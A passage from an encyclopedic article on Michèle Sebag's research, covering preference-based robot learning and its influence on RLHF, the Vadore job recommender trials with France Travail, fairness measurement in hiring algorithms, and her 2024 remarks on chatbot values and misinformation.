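for differences no larger than M. With M = 1, a person facing a difference of 0.1 answers correctly about 66 per cent of the time, and for a difference of 0.5 the figure is 92 per cent.

The program uses these probabilities to judge sets of weights. If a set implies that the person's answer was wrong by 0.1, the program multiplies that set's probability by about 0.34 but keeps the set, so later answers can raise its probability again. Akrour and colleagues let δ vary from one answer to the next, because with a fixed δ a single large slip could permanently mislead the program. Varying δ also allows for people who change their minds or take turns as judge. When the program chooses the next behaviour, however, it ignores possible mistakes in the coming answer. Akrour and colleagues proved that this simplification overstates a candidate's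 expected utility of selection by at most about a twentieth of M.

In one experiment, on a grid of 25 squares, they varied both how often the simulated judge made mistakes and how error-prone the program assumed the judge to be. To their surprise, the judge made more mistakes when the program assumed a less competent judge, whatever the judge's true competence. A program that assumes more errors learns more slowly, so it keeps showing poor behaviours that are hard to compare, which leads to more mistakes. The simulated judge was a formula whose errors depended only on the difference in utility, so the experiment shows how slow learning and mistakes can reinforce each other, but not how a bored or irritated person would react.

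### Results and limits

The table gives the average number of behaviours each method needed to show in the main tests.

| Paper | Task | Behaviours shown | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Robot in a maze | 39 | 140 without a utility function |
| 2012 | Mountain car | 15 | 7 rounds of inverse reinforcement learning |
| 2012 | Cancer treatment | 15 | 2 rounds of inverse reinforcement learning |
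| 2014 | Grid of 25 squares | 30 | |
| 2014 | Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | About 15 with an earlier method |
| 2014 | Riding a bicycle | 15 | About 20 with an earlier method |
| 2014 | Nao robot, 13 states | 10 | |
| 2014 | Nao robot, 20 states | 24 | |

The nearest competitor is an earlier method by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. The pole result depended heavily on the set-up. Akrour and his co-authors supplied nine features that covered the pole's possible angles and speeds, one of them close to the balanced position, and the program had already learned how the cart moves from 33,000 samples. Two answers were then enough to show which feature mattered. On the grid, the features did not reflect which squares were next to each other, and the authors blame this for the slow learning.

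Most of the judges were formulas, so fatigue and boredom did not affect their judgments. In a physical test, Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, learned to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. The authors conclude that a person can teach the robot simple behaviours in minutes. But it had only three actions to choose from, the results are averages of five runs, and the authors do not specify who or what did the ranking. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had also tried the approach on the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in an earlier paper, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

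The judge also had to compare whole behaviours, which for the bicycle could last 30,000 time steps. A person may dislike a long performance because of one short part, and the robot cannot tell which part from a single answer. Akrour and his co-authors suggested that the robot might one day ask whether the problem was its dancing or its running.

In their 2015 talk *Learning with the human in the loop*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer placed the work in a short history of programming. In the 1970s programmers wrote specifications, and in the 1990s they began to supply examples. In the 2010s people could interact with a program whose goal no one had fully specified.

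### Later training on human feedback

The best-known successor is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers. People compared pairs of video clips, a program fitted a reward function to their answers, and an agent learned to maximize that reward. Agents trained this way played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, one of which learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons.

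Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which could learn from raw images. They also used clips of one or two seconds instead of whole behaviours. By their estimate, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour had, using less than ten times as much human time. They describe the features in the earlier papers as hand-coded. That is true of the pole-balancing test, but in APRIL the program built its own features from sensor and motor data.

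Christiano and colleagues did not adopt two of Akrour's ideas. They cited APRIL for the principle of choosing questions by the expected value of the answer, but left that to future work and used a rougher measure, the disagreement between several fitted reward functions. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the right answer. In the 2014 model, people stop making mistakes once the difference between the options is large enough. The 10 per cent assumption is probably more realistic for people who judge hundreds of clips and sometimes press the wrong key.

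OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues, applied to language models a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, for which it cites Christiano's paper. Christiano and colleagues had in turn cited Akrour's papers among a long line of earlier work on learning from ratings and rankings. Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), also describe the field as building on preference-based reinforcement learning, the subject of a 2017 survey that Akrour helped write with Christian Wirth, Gerhard Neumann and Fürnkranz.

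## TAU, the Académie des technologies and public statements on AI

TAU succeeded TAO at the end of 2016, again with Sebag and Schoenauer as joint heads. The name stands for "Tackling the Underspecified", according to SCAI, the artificial intelligence centre of Sorbonne Université. A problem is underspecified when nobody has fully stated its goal. Akrour had worked on one kind of underspecified problem, in which robots learned from a person's rankings without a written reward. Sebag's CV from about 2018 also describes fairness as underspecified. An employer may want a fair hiring program without being able to define what would make it fair.

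In 2021 LRI merged with LIMSI, a neighbouring CNRS laboratory, to form the Laboratoire interdisciplinaire des sciences du numérique (LISN) at Université Paris-Saclay. The research group around TAU kept its laboratory name, A&O, so the same people appear under both names. Vadore's slides, *Job Recommender Systems* (2023), for example, list Sebag in the "INRIA TAU (AO) Team".

### Recommending jobs

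Much of Sebag's applied work in these years concerned recruitment. In 2017 she, Thomas Schmitt, François Gonard and Philippe Caillou published a method for matching applicants to job ads. It built on collaborative filtering, which recommends to one person what similar people chose. This is easy for an online shop, where thousands of customers buy the same product, but a vacancy usually goes to one person and then disappears, so the method also needed the text of the ads and CVs.

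The largest project is Vadore, a partnership with France Travail, the French public employment service (Pôle emploi until 2024). It began in 2018, according to *Recommender System in the Labor-Market*, a page by J-PAL, a research network that funds trials of social policy. Sebag, Caillou and their doctoral students Guillaume Bied and Solal Nathan worked on it with economists at CREST, a research centre near Paris. In *Toward Job Recommendation for All* (2023), Bied, Nathan and colleagues report that their system found the right jobs at least as often as the best existing methods and ran about a hundred times faster, which matters for a service with millions of job seekers and hundreds of thousands of ads.

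The program learns from past hires. One neural network turns a job seeker's record into a list of numbers, a second does the same for a vacancy, and a table of learned weights combines the two lists into a score. During training, the program compares the job a person got with other jobs and computes a penalty:

penalty = max(0, score of other job − score of actual job + margin)

With a margin of 0.1, an actual job that scores 0.70 and another that scores 0.65 give a penalty of 0.05, and the program adjusts the networks to widen the gap. If the other job scores 0.50, the penalty is zero. (The formula in the team's 2026 paper has the two scores the other way round, which would push the right job down the list, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.)

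France Travail's own system compares the ad with what the job seeker asked for, and two thirds of the score depends on occupation and skills. The researchers built a simplified copy of it and found that it ranked ads very differently from Vadore. On average, Vadore's top ad for a person ranked 2,027th in the copy, and the copy's top ad ranked 4,403rd in Vadore.

### A job people like or a job they can get

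Sebag and five co-authors ask which ranking serves job seekers better in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou et al., 2026). They first model a person who looks at vacancies one at a time and applies when the job seems worth the effort of applying and the risk of a painful rejection. The less likely success is, the better the job has to be. If effort and rejection together amount to a loss of 1 unit, the job must offer 10 extra units of benefit when the chance of success is 10 per cent, and 50 when it is 2 per cent.

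From this model they derive a score for the value of showing someone a vacancy:

value = *p* × −ln(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the chance that the person applies and *p* is the chance that an application succeeds. The logarithm comes from an assumption about how individual tastes vary. It gives extra weight to jobs the person is very likely to apply for, because the person probably has more to gain from them. Three invented vacancies show the effect.

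| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance of success | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive but hard to get | 60% | 2% | 0.018 |
| Unattractive but easy to get | 5% | 20% | 0.010 |
| Fairly good on both counts | 30% | 10% | 0.036 |

Ranking the jobs by predicted applications would put the attractive job first, while ranking them only by the chance of success would put the easy one first. The third job is worth about twice as much as the attractive one and more than three times as much as the easy one.

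The researchers then ran two experiments by email in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. They randomly assigned each participant to one algorithm, which picked ten ads for that person.

| | March 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Job seekers invited | 102,314 | 150,000 |
| Job seekers who took part | 18,947 | 30,973 |
| Algorithms compared | 5 | 6 |
| Main gain over search criteria | 15% more clicks | About twice as many applications |

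The best algorithm tested in 2022 kept the half of the ads with the highest hiring scores and reordered them by search criteria. Participants clicked on about 4.8 per cent of its ads, compared with 4.2 per cent for search criteria alone, and gave its ads the highest ratings.

For 2023 the team built Vadore.2, which still predicts hires but also considers the job seeker's criteria and the predicted chance that they will apply. Vadore.2 and an algorithm that predicted only applications each drew about twice as many applications as the search-criteria list. Even so, participants applied for fewer than 1% of the recommended jobs.

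Neither experiment established that the recommendations helped people find work. The researchers observed only three hires in the first. In the second, one algorithm, a mixture of Vadore.2 and search criteria, led to roughly three times as many hires as search criteria alone. That result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and chance could easily produce one such result when five algorithms are compared against the same baseline. There was also no group without recommendations, and about four in five of the people invited did not take part.

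Bied and colleagues also estimate that Vadore.2 comes close to the best ranking their model allows. This is weaker evidence than the count of applications, because they had to estimate each person's chance of success from the algorithms' own scores, and only Vadore.2's score clearly predicted it. A measure that relies so heavily on one algorithm's score will tend to favor that algorithm. The paper describes the outcomes of the second experiment as preregistered, meaning the researchers had declared in advance what they would measure. However, the AEA RCT Registry's *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers* (2025) first became public two years after that experiment ended.

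A much larger trial addresses the question of employment directly. Nathan (2025), in *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France*, describes a plan to follow about 500,000 people in 3,060 "micro-markets", each a group of similar occupations and places. The team sorted these into sets of four similar markets and assigned the four at random:

- In one, nobody receives the trial's recommendations.
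- In another, 25 per cent of job seekers receive weekly recommendations from Vadore.
- In another, 90 per cent receive them.
- In the last, 25 per cent receive recommendations from France Travail's existing system.

The two levels of exposure let the team measure congestion. If a program sends everyone to the same few vacancies, one person may gain at another's expense, and an experiment that compares only individuals would not detect this. The weekly emails were due to run until December 2025 and the whole trial until the end of 2026. Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search* also describes a version that spreads recommendations across vacancies, including those that attract no applications.

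### Measuring unfairness

Sebag's CV describes a research project on "Fair AI", which addresses the problem that a program trained on past hiring decisions can learn the prejudice in them. The project proposes to measure a bias by constructing "shadow" data, which show what the real data would look like if people's gender, age or origin were different, and measuring how far the two differ. One way to do this is to train a program to distinguish the real data from the shadow data. The more easily it succeeds, the stronger the bias. Researchers can then alter the data until the program fails.

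A woman who had been born a man might also have studied something else or worked different hours. To model that case, researchers must change more than the gender entry in her record, so they need to know which other attributes depend on gender. Sebag works on such questions in causal modelling, which tries to learn from data what influences what. She has applied it to the relation between quality of life at work and companies' economic performance.

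Another question in the project is whether a program can distinguish unwanted biases from legitimate ones, such as personal preferences. For example, women might receive ads for jobs closer to home because they asked for shorter commutes. The ads match their request, but the request may reflect an unequal share of childcare, and the records look the same whether or not it does.

*Fairness in job recommendations* (2023), by Bied, Gaillac and colleagues including Sebag, used a rule to make the distinction. It compared the wages, contracts and other features of the jobs that Vadore recommended to men and women, first overall and then for people with the same qualifications and search criteria. The second comparison treats whatever people ask for as a legitimate preference. This is a reasonable choice for an employment service, but it leaves open whether a program could make the distinction itself.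 Slides about the work in *Equité dans les recommandations d'emploi*, from Dares, the labour ministry's statistics department, cover a method for reducing the gaps and the compromise it involves.

*Toward Job Recommendation for All* reports that the gender gap in Vadore's recommendations was statistically similar to the gap in the real data, so by that measure the system didn't increase or reduce the existing inequality.

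The CV's last aim is to probe an existing system from outside and certify that it is fair. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) audited China's four largest job boards in this way. They created pairs of profiles identical except for gender and compared the ads each received. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 per cent less and asked for 0.9 per cent less experience. The ads also contained slightly more stereotypically female language, such as requests for patience or beauty. These gaps are small, but comparing identical profiles measures only the effect of gender itself and misses any inequality that arises because men and women have different careers or ask for different things.

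### The academy and other honours

The Académie des technologies elected Sebag in 2017, according to her CV. LRI announced the election on 13 April 2018. The academy advises the French government and public on technology and its effects on society, and publishes reports with recommendations. Sebag has also sat on its *comité des travaux* (work committee). Since 2016 she has been on the board of DataIA, a Paris-Saclay institute that helped fund Vadore. In 2019 she became a *chevalier* (knight) of the Légion d'honneur, France's highest order of merit.

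In February 2018 the industrial magazine *L'Usine nouvelle* published a portrait of Sebag as a "chercheuse tout-terrain" (all-terrain researcher). In 2021 she spoke at an interdisciplinary conference at École Polytechnique on what escapes artificial intelligence, and gave the summary of the event. She later recorded a two-part interview for TESaCo, a project on emerging technologies at the Académie des sciences morales et politiques. One part covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the other how programs learn internal models.

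### What chatbots should not say

Sebag set out her views on chatbots on 10 July 2024, when an academy working group presented its analysis of generative AI and misinformation. The academy published the transcript, *IA générative et mésinformation* (Curien, 2024), with a notice that the speakers' remarks are not its official position.

Sebag described three stages in building a chatbot. Developers first teach it to produce language, then to hold a conversation, and finally to avoid saying certain things. She called the result of this last stage a "superego", after Freud's term for the part of the mind that holds moral prohibitions. Earlier voice assistants lacked it, she said, and became toxic or racist when their users were.

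She mainly argued that somebody has to choose the values in this superego. The choice depends on the designers' culture, which for most current chatbots is English-speaking. She therefore regarded chatbots closer to French culture as a matter of national sovereignty. The people who train the system interpret the designers' instructions through their own values, and may disagree, for example, on whether burning a flag at a demonstration is good or bad.

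This problem hardly arose in Akrour's experiments, where the robot had to satisfy only the judge who ranked its behaviour. Chatbot developers collect judgements from relatively few people and apply them to every user. Sebag's flag example shows how those people could disagree, but she gave no figures on how often they do or how much their disagreement changes a chatbot's answers.

Sebag also said that nobody can trace these biases, because deep learning works as a black box. She found this especially worrying in health, justice and recruitment. Her claim is more convincing for the source of a bias than for its existence. A developer may be unable to link an answer to the person whose judgement shaped it, but outsiders can vary one detail of a question and compare the answers. Zhang and Kuhn did this with job boards and identified the main cause of the gaps, which was how the boards match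 the text of ads to the gender on a new user's profile. A chatbot is harder to audit, because people can ask it almost anything and it answers in free text.

She also argued that developers train AI on the world as it is, and so risk making the world's faults permanent. Her own research on Vadore provides some evidence for this, since its recommendations reproduced a gender gap about as large as the one in the data. This also suggests that a system can preserve an inequality without making it worse.

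Sebag told a story about ChatGPT to show that later corrections are superficial. After critics called it too "woke" and too favourable to the Democrats, she said, people retrained its upper layers on speeches by Donald Trump's vice-president. Overnight it began to describe human influence on the climate and Trump's election defeat as matters of debate. She did not say who had done this or when. If the story is accurate, it shows that a little extra training can change the opinions a chatbot expresses, but it does not show where the earlier opinions came from.

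In another example, Sebag said that people who ask ChatGPT for their own biography get a mixture of facts and far-fetched guesses, because a language model invents details when it has no good basis for a prediction. The example illustrates a well-known weakness but doesn't show how common it is. Readers can easily try it, though the results depend on the model and on whether it can search the web.

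Sebag was more optimistic about reliability than about values. Citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, she said that the real breakthrough was letting anyone use ChatGPT, because users' questions and complaints help to improve it. She thought nobody knows how far this can go. Developers can use conversations to train later versions, although the model does not normally change during a conversation. She also mentioned research that combines language models with formal systems of logic or mathematics to make them more reliable.

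The academy later published a full report, *IA générative & mésinformation*, which has sections on the biases of language models and on how to control them. Its six proposals include a "ChatPedia" within the national education system and penalties for disinformation campaigns that benefit foreign powers.

### Emeritus researcher

LISN's March 2023 organization chart lists Sebag as head of A&O, which then had 19 doctoral students. The March 2024 chart lists her as emeritus and Sylvain Chevallier of Université Paris-Saclay as head of the group. The transcript of her academy talk in July 2024 still describes her as a research director and head of the group, which was out of date. The April 2026 chart also lists her as emeritus, and by then Schoenauer was too.

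Besides the 2026 paper on job recommendations, ML Anthology's *Sebag, Michele* lists two conference papers from 2025. One, written with Shuyu Dong and colleagues, presents a method for finding causal relations among large numbers of variables. The other, with Nicolas Atienza, Johanne Cohen and Christophe Labreuche, is about protecting a classifier from inputs unlike its training data and from inputs altered to fool it.

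Sebag is also a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. J-PAL lists her as a researcher on a project it selected in 2025. The project uses Vadore to recommend candidates to employers, the reverse of its original task. The team plans to test whether this fills vacancies faster and whether the program ranks women or people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods too low.
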